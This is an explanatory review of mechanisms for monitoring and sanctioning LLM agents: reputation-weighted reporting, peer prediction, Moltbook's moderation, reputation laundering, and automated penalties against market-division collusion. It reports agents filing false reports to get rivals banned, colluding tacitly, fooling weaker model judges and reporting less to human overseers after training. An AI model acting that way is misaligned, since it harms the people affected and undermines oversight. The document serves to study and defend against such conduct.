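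The gap between the rules widens over time. Under RepVote, an agent that files enough valid reports first can make 100 false reports out of 300 without falling below 2/3. The threefold penalty allows 42, and EscRepVote allows 9.

But EscRepVote also heavily penalizes honest agents that file many reports. Ye and Steinhardt prove that an agent's reputation falls towards zero if its share of false reports settles at any level above zero. An honest agent with 90 valid reports and 10 mistakes has a reputation of 0.89 under RepVote but only 0.36 under EscRepVote. Fifteen rounds are probably too few for this to matter much, but a permanent platform would need some way to reduce the penalty for old mistakes.

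### Which mechanism worked best

The true and false positive rates both rise as the platform removes more agents during a run. Ye and Steinhardt plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate, measure the area under the curve, and divide it by the area that random removals would give over the same range of false positive rates. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher scores are better. The scores below are averages over eight runs. The last column shows how much text EscRepVote's verifier processed, relative to Checked.

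| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote | EscRepVote's verifier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 | 0.76 |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 0.96 |
| Social media, abuse hinted | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 0.70 |
| Social media, abuse ordered | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
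| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 | 0.63 |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 | 0.96 |
| Chatbot, abuse hinted | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 | 0.93 |
| Chatbot, abuse ordered | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 | 0.75 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 | 1.06 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 | 1.40 |
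| Fishery, abuse hinted | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| Fishery, abuse ordered | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 | 0.69 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and missed second place in the other by 0.01. Backfire had the best score in five settings, all with prompts that hinted at abuse or ordered it. Agents with those prompts file many false reports, so Backfire removes them quickly. But it had the worst score in the table, 0.72, against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment. A platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect is therefore safer with EscRepVote.

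Reputation also often reduced the verifier's work. EscRepVote's verifier did less work than Checked's in eight of the 12 settings, although it did 71% more in one. Backfire's did less than Checked's in nine. Its lowest workload relative to Checked's was 14%, in the fishery with agents ordered to abuse reports, probably because few agents were left to report anyone.

The scores don't show how many bad agents a mechanism removes. Suppose one mechanism ends with a true positive rate of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and another ends with 0.9 and 0.3. If each mechanism's two rates rise in proportion, both mechanisms score exactly 3. But deterrence depends on the difference between the rates, which is 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that EscRepVote catches bad agents more slowly in some settings.

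Chance also affects the scores. In a separate test with four runs per setting, Ye and Steinhardt varied k in the chatbot environment with agents told to win. The scores for k = 1, 3, 5 and 7 were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64. They attribute this erratic pattern to random variation. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, and EscRepVote's consistency across settings is better evidence than any single score.

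### What the simulations leave out

The better mechanisms mostly filtered out bad reports and removed bad agents, and probably did not work through deterrence. Agents were told in their instructions that a report could get its target banned, but not that a false report could harm the accuser. They saw who had been banned, but not who had reported whom or which reports the verifier had upheld. Like the players in Teo's public goods game, they had little chance to respond to a penalty they didn't know about. It is still unknown whether well-informed agents would lie less.

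Ye and Steinhardt also divided their agents into good and bad. Many real agents would presumably fall in between, for example by reporting honestly except when a close competitor is involved. Removal was the only penalty, though a platform could also suspend agents or make their posts less visible.

Ye and Steinhardt name as a limitation that no agent in the simulations specifically tried to fool the verifier. The verifier would be an obvious target, since the accuser's reason goes straight into its prompt. It is also more than 100 times smaller than the agents it checks. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Those judges assessed answers to questions rather than reports of violations, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test the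 verifier against deliberate deception.

Finally, banned agents could not come back under a new name. On an open platform, an agent with a reputation of 0.13 could return to 0.67 by opening a new account, so the scheme depends on being able to tie a reputation to a particular agent.

### Why monitor at all?

The good agents in these simulations reported violations because their instructions told them to. An agent that cares only about its own reward has less reason to report, because reading other agents' posts takes effort and everyone else shares the benefit when the platform removes a violator. This is second-order free riding again, except that the effort now goes into looking for violations instead of punishing them.

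Without such instructions, agents' willingness to report varies widely by model. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave teams of agents coding tasks that had no honest solution. In some teams, a scripted teammate announced in the team chat that it had cheated. Nobody paid the other agents to report this. Among those told that a human auditor reviewed the chat, 31.0% mentioned the cheating in their final reports, compared with 29.0% of the rest. The two Claude models did so about 87–97% of the time, and the other five models 0–20%.

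Training can also reduce reporting. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to work together as a company, with a single reward for the whole group. The agents still refused harmful acts, but they reported less to human overseers in two of three test scenarios. In one of these, the share of runs with a report fell from 77% to zero. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training never rewarded reporting, but they did not test that explanation.

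Ye and Steinhardt suggest two remedies for future work. A platform could pay small bonuses for reports that turn out to be accurate, or require agents to review one another from time to time. They warn that either could create new opportunities for abuse.

### Paying agents to check one another

*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) set out a payment scheme for software agents before LLM agents existed. Agents pay for checks with the same tokens they need for posting. The scheme uses no outside money, and it has no fines because agents could avoid them by leaving and rejoining under another name.

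In each round of their model, a random agent can post something. Posting costs the agent one token and brings it a benefit of 1. The platform asks for volunteers to check the post and picks one at random. Checking takes effort, which counts as a loss of less than 1 for the volunteer. If the post breaks a rule, the platform discards it and the volunteer receives tokens.

Assume for now that all breaches are accidents and that a share b of posts breaks a rule. The reward for finding a breach is 1/b tokens. If b is 0.2, a checker finds a breach in one of every five checks and earns five tokens for it. The checker therefore earns an average of one token per check, which is the price of a post.

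Agents can use tokens only to post, so an agent volunteers to check when it has fewer than a certain number and stops when it has enough. The total supply has to stay constant because with too many tokens nobody would need to volunteer, and with too few, agents often couldn't afford to post. To keep it constant, the posting fee goes to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent pays the checker's reward.

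Alechina and colleagues prove that this works if there are enough agents and they care enough about the future. Under those conditions, there is a volunteering threshold that no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating from. Every post is then checked, so no accidental breach gets through. However, the outcome in which nobody volunteers and all posts go up unchecked is also stable. The platform therefore has to announce the better arrangement and get enough agents to follow it.

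The scheme assumes that a checker can prove any breach with evidence that others can verify almost instantly, so a false report earns nothing. That assumption is reasonable for a copied image, for example, but less so for a misleading product claim. The scheme is also better protected than EscRepVote against agents that rejoin under a new name. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent can't spend its tokens, leave and come back with a fresh supply.

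### Deliberate breaches

Perfect enforcement becomes impossible if agents can profit from deliberately breaking the rules. If the checkers caught every breach, nobody would attempt one, so the checkers would never earn a reward and would stop checking. Breaches would then become profitable again.

Alechina and colleagues therefore let the platform choose a small share of bad posts, β\*, to tolerate. An honest post is worth 1 to the agent that posts it, and a bad post is worth κ, which is greater than 1. The platform checks a random share 1 − 1/κ of posts, and waits until a post has been submitted before deciding whether to check it. If κ is 2, the platform checks half of posts, so a bad post gets through half the time and is worth 1 on average, the same as an honest one.

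The deterrence condition holds with equality here. The chance of being caught is 1 − 1/κ and the loss is the full value of the post, κ, so the expected loss is κ − 1, equal to the gain from cheating.

An agent that does equally well whether or not it cheats might cheat with any frequency. To keep the cheating rate at β\*, the platform tracks the share of bad posts so far, β, and adjusts the share of posts it checks to 1 − β\*/(βκ). Suppose κ is 2 and β\* is 1%. If the share of bad posts rises to 2%, the platform checks 75% of posts and cheating becomes a losing strategy. If it falls to 0.5%, the platform stops checking and cheating becomes profitable again.

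The designer can make β\* as small as desired, but not zero. The platform depends on some cheating, because the checkers earn nothing without it. The reward for each find also grows as cheating becomes rarer. At a 1% cheating rate, the checker gets 100 tokens, and another agent must have 100 tokens available to pay.

Checkers could also collude by approving each other's bad posts. Because the platform picks checkers at random, a post by a member of a ten-agent group would go to another member less than 1% of the time in a population of 1,000. Alechina and colleagues suggest countering larger groups by assigning several checkers to each post and requiring all of them to approve it.

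In their simulations, 1,000 agents were enough to keep the distribution of tokens close to the theory's prediction. Even from an extreme starting point, the distribution settled after about five rounds per agent. But the simulated agents were simple programs that followed the volunteering rule, so the results don't show whether LLM agents would follow it.

### When there is no proof

Many breaches are a matter of judgement. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) handles these cases by replacing the single checker with a randomly chosen committee that votes. Since nobody can prove who is right, each member's payment depends on whether their vote agrees with the others', an approach called peer prediction.

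A member that votes with the committee gets nothing if the verdict is "acceptable" and slightly less than (1 − b)/b tokens if it is "unacceptable", where b is again the share of bad posts. A member that votes against the committee loses one token. If one post in ten is bad, the reward for a correct "unacceptable" vote is just under nine tokens. An agent that rejects every post without checking loses one token nine times out of ten and gains just under nine once, so it loses a little on average. An honest checker earns about 0.9 tokens per post if mistakes are rare.

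Honest voting is stable under these payments, but so is everyone voting that every post is acceptable. Committees are also expensive. If each check costs a tenth of what a post is worth, a ten-member committee costs as much as the post itself. A cheaper method starts with five members and adds five more only if fewer than four agree. If each member is wrong 10% of the time, this uses an average of about 5.4 members per post.

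The calculation assumes that members make mistakes independently and that few of them collude. But agents running on the same model may well make the same mistakes. And in a population as bad as Ye and Steinhardt's, a random committee of ten would have at least five bad members about 62% of the time, which is enough votes to reject a good post under the committee's rules.

Qiu and colleagues have since applied peer prediction to language models. A separate "expert" model estimates how likely one agent's answer is, first without and then with another agent's answer to the same question. The second agent's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. If its answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score, if all the models start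 with the same beliefs about how answers are related. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately stable when the pool of models is large and varied.

They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to be deceptive, then trained it with these scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Peer prediction might therefore let a platform reward honest reports without a strong verifier. But the models in these experiments had nothing to gain from a particular answer, whereas an agent that wants a competitor banned will report honestly only if the reward is worth more to it than the competitor's removal.

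## Moltbook: moderation on a social network for agents

Moltbook is a public social network whose agents belong to real people, unlike the agents Ye and Steinhardt created for their experiment. Matt Schlicht, the chief executive of Octane AI, launched it in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit. Agents write posts and comments in topic communities called submolts, vote on one another's contributions and collect karma, a running score. Humans are only supposed to read.

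Most of the agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a personal assistant on its owner's computer. The owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file of instructions. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. It did this every few hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February. Moltbook's operators therefore wrote part of the agents' instructions as well as the site's rules.

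### Moderators, records and owners

Each submolt has an owner, moderators and ordinary users. According to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), moderators enforce local norms and can pin or feature posts. Agents hold these positions too. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of the network's activity, shows a small group of them running several communities each. Built In's *Meet Moltbook, the Social Media Site Where AI Agents Run Wild* reports that Schlicht's bot, Clawd Clawderberg, helped run and moderate the whole site. The operators kept the records and issued the keys that agents need to post.

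Accounts were only weakly linked to people. An agent registers with a single request to the server, and a human can then claim it by email and a post on X. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes this link as optional. By June 2026, the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents, and humans had verified 206,839 of them, or 7%.

Estimates of how many agents each person runs differ widely. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. It found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all with one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But researchers at the security firm Wiz, with access to the site's database, found only 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents each.

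The two figures cover different groups, since Wiz counted every registration and Zerhoudi and colleagues counted linked profiles. The linked-profile data still can't rule out bot farms, because somebody running 50 agents through 50 throwaway X accounts would look like 50 separate owners. About 71% of the X accounts had neither a picture nor a bio, and the median account had no followers.

### What happened when the rules changed

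Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes, then compared activity before and after each. Four of the changes relate to moderation.

| Date (2026) | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits of 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community during an agent's first 24 hours | Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
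| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a new post becomes visible; looser rules on following others | Posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, with a rule against posting "just because it's been a while" | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

They conclude that hard constraints work and that soft guidance works only if it becomes a step in the checklist. The limits on newcomers fit this conclusion best. They are a form of blocking, since a server can refuse a newcomer's 21st comment. But newcomers averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, despite a stated cap of three, so enforcement may have been incomplete.

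The other cases fit less well. The ban on crypto promotion, as quoted in the paper, was a line of text in the skill file, but Zerhoudi and colleagues count it as a hard filter. Total posting fell at the same time, so crypto's share of the main community dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. After 25 February, crypto's share rose from 15.1% to 53.1%. Posts halved in March after another written instruction, which the agents could have ignored. None of these comparisons has a control group, and tens of thousands of agents joined during the same weeks.

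### Do agents correct one another?

The main evidence that agents on Moltbook push back when a post tells others to do something comes from *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026), which studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents.

The study classified posts and comments by keywords. A post counted as "action-inducing" if it contained at least one term from a list that included "do", "run", "should", "must" and "how to". By this measure, 7,173 posts (18.4%) were action-inducing. A comment counted as norm enforcement if it contained a warning such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". The other categories were endorsement, toxicity and "other".

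Most replies fell into the remainder. Endorsement was more common than norm enforcement, and toxic replies were rare. Norm enforcement made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts, and endorsement made up a slightly smaller share. Manik and Wang call this selective social regulation. Their text gives only the direction of the difference, without rates or a significance test, so it doesn't establish how often agents corrected one another.

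The keyword results could also have other explanations. "I do wonder what I should remember" contains two cues but is not an instruction, and a long post is more likely to contain a cue by chance. A post about server security will tend to attract comments with the word "unsafe" whether or not anyone objects to it. Reading a few hundred of the replies would have helped to separate warnings from other mentions of risk.

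Manik and Wang's sample of comments is also small, with about one comment for every seven posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected about five comments per post. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed 19 million comments and 4 million posts in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, also nearly five per post. Manik and Wang's data may therefore leave out most of the replies to their posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded the opposite, finding no evidence that agents enforced community norms. Downvotes on posts amounted to 0.6% of upvotes, and 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes. They report that downvotes make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit. Using a classifier trained on human debates, they also found that only 0.01% of replies disagreed with the message before them.

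At that rate, Manik and Wang's entire sample would contain less than one disagreement. Either their keywords matched many comments that were not objections, or the classifier missed politely phrased objections. The votes don't show which explanation is right, because agents mostly followed the checklist, which had no instruction to vote for most of the period.

A higher rate of warnings also would not show that agents correct one another spontaneously. Moltbook's instruction files recommended that agents correct wrong posts, so an agent that posts a warning may be following instructions too. A warning also has no consequences for its target unless somebody acts on it. Manik and Wang could not see whether any agent carried out a risky instruction or refrained because of a reply.

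Peer pressure did not stop the worst accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 27.6% of the items in a filtered dataset as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a much broader category than the insults and hostility in Manik and Wang's study. Ten of 30,528 authors produced a fifth of these items and together received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

### Who wrote the posts?

Even a perfect count of corrections would not show what the agents did on their own. Fortune (2026) reports that owners direct their agents to join Moltbook and typically give them simple personality traits. An owner can also dictate a post, and a human can post directly by sending the same commands an agent would. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of 61 days of data, states that researchers cannot tell whether an account is autonomous, directed by a human or operated by one.

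Some of the best-known posts were fake. One seemed to show an agent urging others to develop a secret language. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that humans staged the post by exploiting the site's security holes.

Those security holes also made Moltbook's records unreliable. In the site's first week, an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent. Wiz then found a key in the site's public code that gave full read and write access to its data. Moltbook fixed both quickly, but a moderator who banned an agent for a post from that period could not be sure that the agent had written it.

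### New owner, new terms

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr, for Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*. The site was still active in late 2026.

A few days after the purchase, Moltbook changed its terms of service. The new terms are much longer, make users solely responsible for their agents' "actions or omissions" and give agents no legal standing, according to AiNews. Digital Today also reports that users must now take full responsibility for their agents. Moltbook reportedly cancelled all existing keys too, so owners had to verify themselves and accept the new terms before their agents could post again.

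Making owners responsible is one way to deal with operators who replace banned accounts. Banning the ten worst accounts would have removed a fifth of the harmful items, but only if their operators had not come back. Six of the ten had almost the same record, each with 13,000 to 16,000 harmful items that made up 64–65% of its output. They may have been copies of one agent, though the data can't confirm it. If they were, their operator could have replaced them within minutes.

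### Why reputation may not attach to an agent

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that this weakness affects every reputation system for LLM agents. The title refers to the psychiatric disorder in which one person has several distinct identities. Courts have long struggled to assign responsibility in such cases.

Reputation works as a loop. Others observe what someone does, attach a judgement to that person's name, and decide whether to deal with them again. The prospect of losing business then keeps the person honest. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for this loop:

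- The identity persists.
- Past behaviour predicts future behaviour.
- The same parties meet repeatedly.
- They remember what happened.
- Third parties can observe it.
- A bad reputation hurts.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others learn from seeing someone punished.

Four features of LLM agents break these conditions. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of them without changing the agent's name. Its character can shift with a new prompt, or even over a long conversation. Its model does not learn from a penalty, because the weights stay fixed during use and the operator can wipe the agent's memory. Anyone who controls an agent can also copy it at almost no cost.

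The owner of a seller's agent with a five-star rating in the second-hand camera market could replace its model with a cheaper one that makes more false promises, and buyers would still see five stars. If the rating fell, the owner could discard the account and start the same agent under a new name. Someone else could also build an imitation of the agent and benefit from the resemblance. Hu and colleagues call these config-swap, clean-slate and fork laundering, respectively. In each case, the rating is attached to the account rather than to the system that produces the agent's behaviour.

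They support the argument with older mathematical results. In a model by Nowak and Sigmund, strangers can sustain cooperation only if

**q > c/b**

where q is the chance of knowing the other party's reputation, c the cost of helping and b the benefit to the one who receives help. If help costs 1 and brings 4, q must exceed 0.25. Suppose q is 0.4, but half of the ratings describe a model that the owner has since replaced. The useful value of q is then only 0.2, and cooperation fails.

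Friedman and Resnick proved that when participants can freely take new names, no arrangement does better than making newcomers "pay dues" before others trust them. The token scheme of Alechina and colleagues does roughly this, but EscRepVote does not.

### Verified owners, deposits and liability

One reply is to attach the reputation to a verified owner, who would then keep a bad rating even after swapping the model. Hu and colleagues accept that company reputations work because real people lose money or face prosecution when a company misbehaves. That reasoning also supports rating an agent's owner. But verification has to identify a person who cannot easily get another identity, and an X account with no followers does not do that.

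A deposit makes a new identity expensive even if the platform doesn't know who the owner is. Suppose a seller caught cheating loses a deposit D and must spend C on a new account. Ignoring other losses, the deterrence condition becomes p(D + C) ≥ Δπ. In the camera example, with a gain of $100 and a detection chance of 0.5, D + C must be at least $200. If accounts are free, the deposit alone must be at least $200. Honest newcomers must also put up this money, and they risk losing it through a mistaken verdict.

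Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake accounts unprofitable, but they object that this is economic regulation instead of reputation, and that it leaves the agent as changeable as before. Whether deposits count as regulation or reputation matters little to a platform that only wants fewer breaches. The objection about changeability is more serious, because a buyer still can't infer from past sales how a new model will behave.

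Hu and colleagues' proposal includes a technical remedy for this problem, called configuration binding. A cryptographic record ties the agent's name to its exact model, prompt, tools and memory, and any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. But an agent's memory changes all the time, and companies often update models without notice, so if every change counts, no agent will keep a reputation for long. They leave open how fine-grained the record should be.

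The deployer can also be held legally liable, and Moltbook tries to do this by contract in its new terms. Hu and colleagues think this works while an identifiable operator runs the agent, but becomes less fair and less effective as agents delegate to other agents. The person at the end of a long chain of delegation may be blamed for something they could not foresee or control. Some agents may also have no owner left, for instance because their owner abandoned them without switching them off.

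For such cases, Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for "algorithmic corporations". These would be legal entities that humans own and AI systems run. They could own property and be sued, so a court could collect damages from the corporation regardless of which model was running it. Hu and colleagues consider this a useful complement, but note that it restructures liability and does not make the agent itself accountable.

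### What punishment can still do

Hu and colleagues conclude that all four purposes of punishment set out by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation) fail for LLM agents. Their case is strongest against retribution, which has no clear place here because it requires someone who can suffer.

Incapacitation means preventing an offender from offending again. Hu and colleagues argue that deleting one copy of an agent is futile when another can start in seconds. But a copy needs access to a platform to do harm there, and Moltbook can remove that access by cancelling its key. If Moltbook knows the owner, it can cancel the keys of all that owner's agents. How long the ban lasts then depends on how hard it is for the owner to get a new identity.

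They argue that punishment has little deterrent effect because an agent with fixed weights can't carry a fear of it from one session to the next. But an agent can respond to a penalty described in its instructions or recent history without fearing it. The o1-mini agent that left the sanctioning group in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game also had fixed weights. An owner who wants to keep an account can include the threat of a ban in the agent's instructions for every session. Whether the agent then complies has to be tested for each model.

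Deterring owners is more promising, since they remember penalties and have money to lose. It works best for behaviour they control, such as the choice of model or an order to promote a coin, and less well on Moltbook, where agents take new instructions from the platform every half hour. If a badly written checklist causes thousands of agents to post spam, penalizing their owners will mainly lead the owners to disconnect them.

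Agents may be incapable of rehabilitation in the sense of moral growth, but a platform only needs their behaviour to change. An owner can change an agent's behaviour by rewriting its prompt, correcting its memory or replacing its model. Moltbook's operators could change the behaviour of all agents at once. In March, posting fell by half after they rewrote the checklist, and they did not have to punish anyone. A platform that requires an owner to fix an agent before lifting its suspension still has to check that the owner did so and that the fixed version is the one that returns.

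## A two-firm market: automatic detection, fixed penalties and a public log

Moltbook's operators changed behaviour mostly by rewriting the agents' instructions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead tried to deter rule-breaking with penalties. Their agents ran two competing firms. One ordinary program looked for signs of collusion and another imposed penalties from a fixed list, so no agent had to report another and no language model had to judge a case.

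### Two firms and two products

The market follows a model that the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. Here two firms both make products A and B, and buyers do not care which firm made a unit. If the firms together make Q units of a product, its price in dollars is

**P = 100 − Q/2**

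Firm 1 makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50. Firm 2 makes A for $50 and B for $40. Each firm can make at most 100 units a round, counting A and B together.

If Firm 2 makes q₂ units of A, Firm 1 earns the most from A by making 60 − q₂/2 units. If Firm 1 makes q₁ units, Firm 2 earns the most by making 50 − q₁/2. Both conditions hold when Firm 1 makes 46.7 units and Firm 2 makes 26.7. For product B, the quantities are reversed. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. This is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the usual benchmark for firms that do not coordinate.

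The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If Firm 1 makes 60 units of A and no B, and Firm 2 does the reverse, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. But each firm is then tempted to enter the other's market. Firm 1 would earn an extra $200 by adding 20 units of B, but this would cost Firm 2 $600. If both firms did this, each would earn $1,400.

US regulators treat market division as illegal, but LLM agents may divide a market without any agreement. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) ran this market for 50 rounds with agents that could not communicate but each kept their own notes. The first version of the study used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. With the costs above, each firm came to specialize in the product it made more cheaply in all ten reported runs, often settling at about 80 units of that product and 5 of the other.

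### How collusive is an 80/5 split?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate this result and then suppress the collusion. To measure collusion, they built a scale from two statistics.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration within a product as the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, it ranges from 0.5 (equal shares) to 1 (a monopoly). In an 80/5 split, the firms' shares of each product are 80/85 and 5/85, so the HHI is 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89. Under competition, it would be 0.54.

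The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of a firm's two outputs divided by their mean, measures how much the firm specialises. For outputs of 80 and 5, the mean is 42.5 and each output differs from it by 37.5, so the CV is 37.5/42.5 ≈ 0.88. Under competition it would be 0.27.

Each statistic is then converted to a fractional excess over its competitive value. The CV excess here is (0.88 − 0.27)/0.27, or about 2.2. The two excesses together place a run on a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A CV excess above 1.5 is enough for tier 4. A firm exceeds that threshold when it puts more than about 84% of its output into one product.

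### From manifest to penalty

Before the first round, the system publishes a file called the manifest. It contains the governance graph, which lists the five states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined, credited and suspended) and the permitted moves between them. The manifest also sets the size of the fines and the conditions for each move. The enforcement program can do only what the manifest specifies.

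After each round, a detector called the Oracle examines the firms' outputs and market shares for four signals:

- **Synchronous moves:** several firms change their output by a large percentage in the same direction at once.
- **Variance collapse:** the firms' outputs of a product stay nearly equal for several rounds.
- **High concentration:** the HHI is high.
- **Specialisation:** a firm's CV is high.

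The signals partly conflict, since firms can look suspicious for being too similar or too different. An 80/5 split would trigger the last two signals.

When the signals cross their thresholds, the Oracle opens a case. A decision procedure written into the manifest then requests a change in the firm's state, such as from active to warned. The Controller, the program that enforces the rules, checks that the manifest allows this change and that no waiting period applies. If so, it makes the change and applies the penalty. It records each decision, including refused requests, in an append-only log with the evidence and a fingerprint of the manifest in force, so an auditor can replay the case.

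Penalties escalate from a warning, which costs the firm nothing, to fines and then suspension. The three levels of fine take 35%, 75% and 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspension forces the firm's output to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Suspending a firm is an awkward penalty in a two-firm market because it gives the other firm a monopoly. If Firm 2 were suspended, Firm 1's best plan would be 55 units of A and 45 of B, at prices of $72.50 and $77.50. Buyers would pay more than under the collusion the suspension was meant to punish.

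Firms can also return to good standing. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can return by showing sustained recovery. It can also earn a credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery and use it to lower its fine level by one. One condition for relief is an HHI of at most 0.65. If the two firms mirror each other, each can meet this condition with up to about 77% of its output in one product, which would still count as strong collusion (tier 3) on the tier scale.

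### A firm that lost its whole profit

Every round, the agents' prompts include a short notice that lists the kinds of behaviour being monitored, gives each firm's status and explains how to recover. One published notice concerns Firm 2 in a market run by two GPT-5 Mini agents.

The graph has no direct route from good standing to a fine, so this firm must have received a warning first. By round 11 it had paid $3,028.20 in penalties, the last of them $1,442 at a rate of 100%. The total is consistent with two earlier fines on the same profit of $1,442, one of $504.70 at 35% and one of $1,081.50 at 75%. In round 25 the firm was still "penalised", with no clean rounds recorded, while its rival was in good standing.

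In this case, the ladder worked as written but did not change the firm's behaviour for long. The firm also made no cartel profit, earning two dollars less than the $1,444 it would have earned under competition.

Whether fines of this size could deter a successful cartel depends heavily on how many rounds pass before the Oracle acts. Perfect division earns each firm $356 more per round than competition. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which cancels less than two rounds of that gain, and a 100% fine cancels about five.

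### Ninety runs under each condition

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, the prompt added a written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, which the researchers call a constitution. The prompt also warned that regulators might monitor the firms, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored the ban. The third used the manifest, Oracle and Controller.

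The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs per condition, so each condition had 90 runs.

| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Enforced institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe (tiers 3–4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
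| Mean HHI excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Mean CV excess | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Mean total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The institution cut severe collusion from 45 runs to 5. Without a rule, the average CV corresponds to a firm that puts about 78% of its output into one product. With the institution, that share fell to 65%, almost the competitive figure of 64%. The mean tier fell for all six pairs of models, so the effect does not depend on any one model.

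The written ban had no consistent effect. With the ban, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Both prompts also told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and the ban set no penalty for dividing the market to do so.

Over 90 runs, the institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took at least one enforcement action in 81 of those runs. The Controller refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firm had not shown signs of coordination for long enough.

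The penalties did not deter every breach, as there were almost five fines per run on average. Some of these fines may have taught firms to comply later. The first sanction took effect around round 5 on average, but the totals do not show whether fines became rarer after that.

### Less specialisation or less collusion?

The Oracle and the outcome scale use the same two statistics. Notices also told firms to "diversify across commodities", which lowers both statistics. A firm that followed this advice would avoid fines and receive a low tier even if it did nothing to help buyers. The experiment therefore clearly shows that the institution reduced specialisation, but not whether it reduced the harm from collusion.

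The difference is large in this market. The table compares three outcomes, using the costs and demand above. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay, summed over both products.

| Each firm's output | Tier | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (competition) | 0 | $63.33 | $1,444 | $2,689 |
| 80 and 5 | 4 | $57.50 | $1,438 | $3,613 |
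| 60 and 0 (perfect division) | 4 | $70.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |

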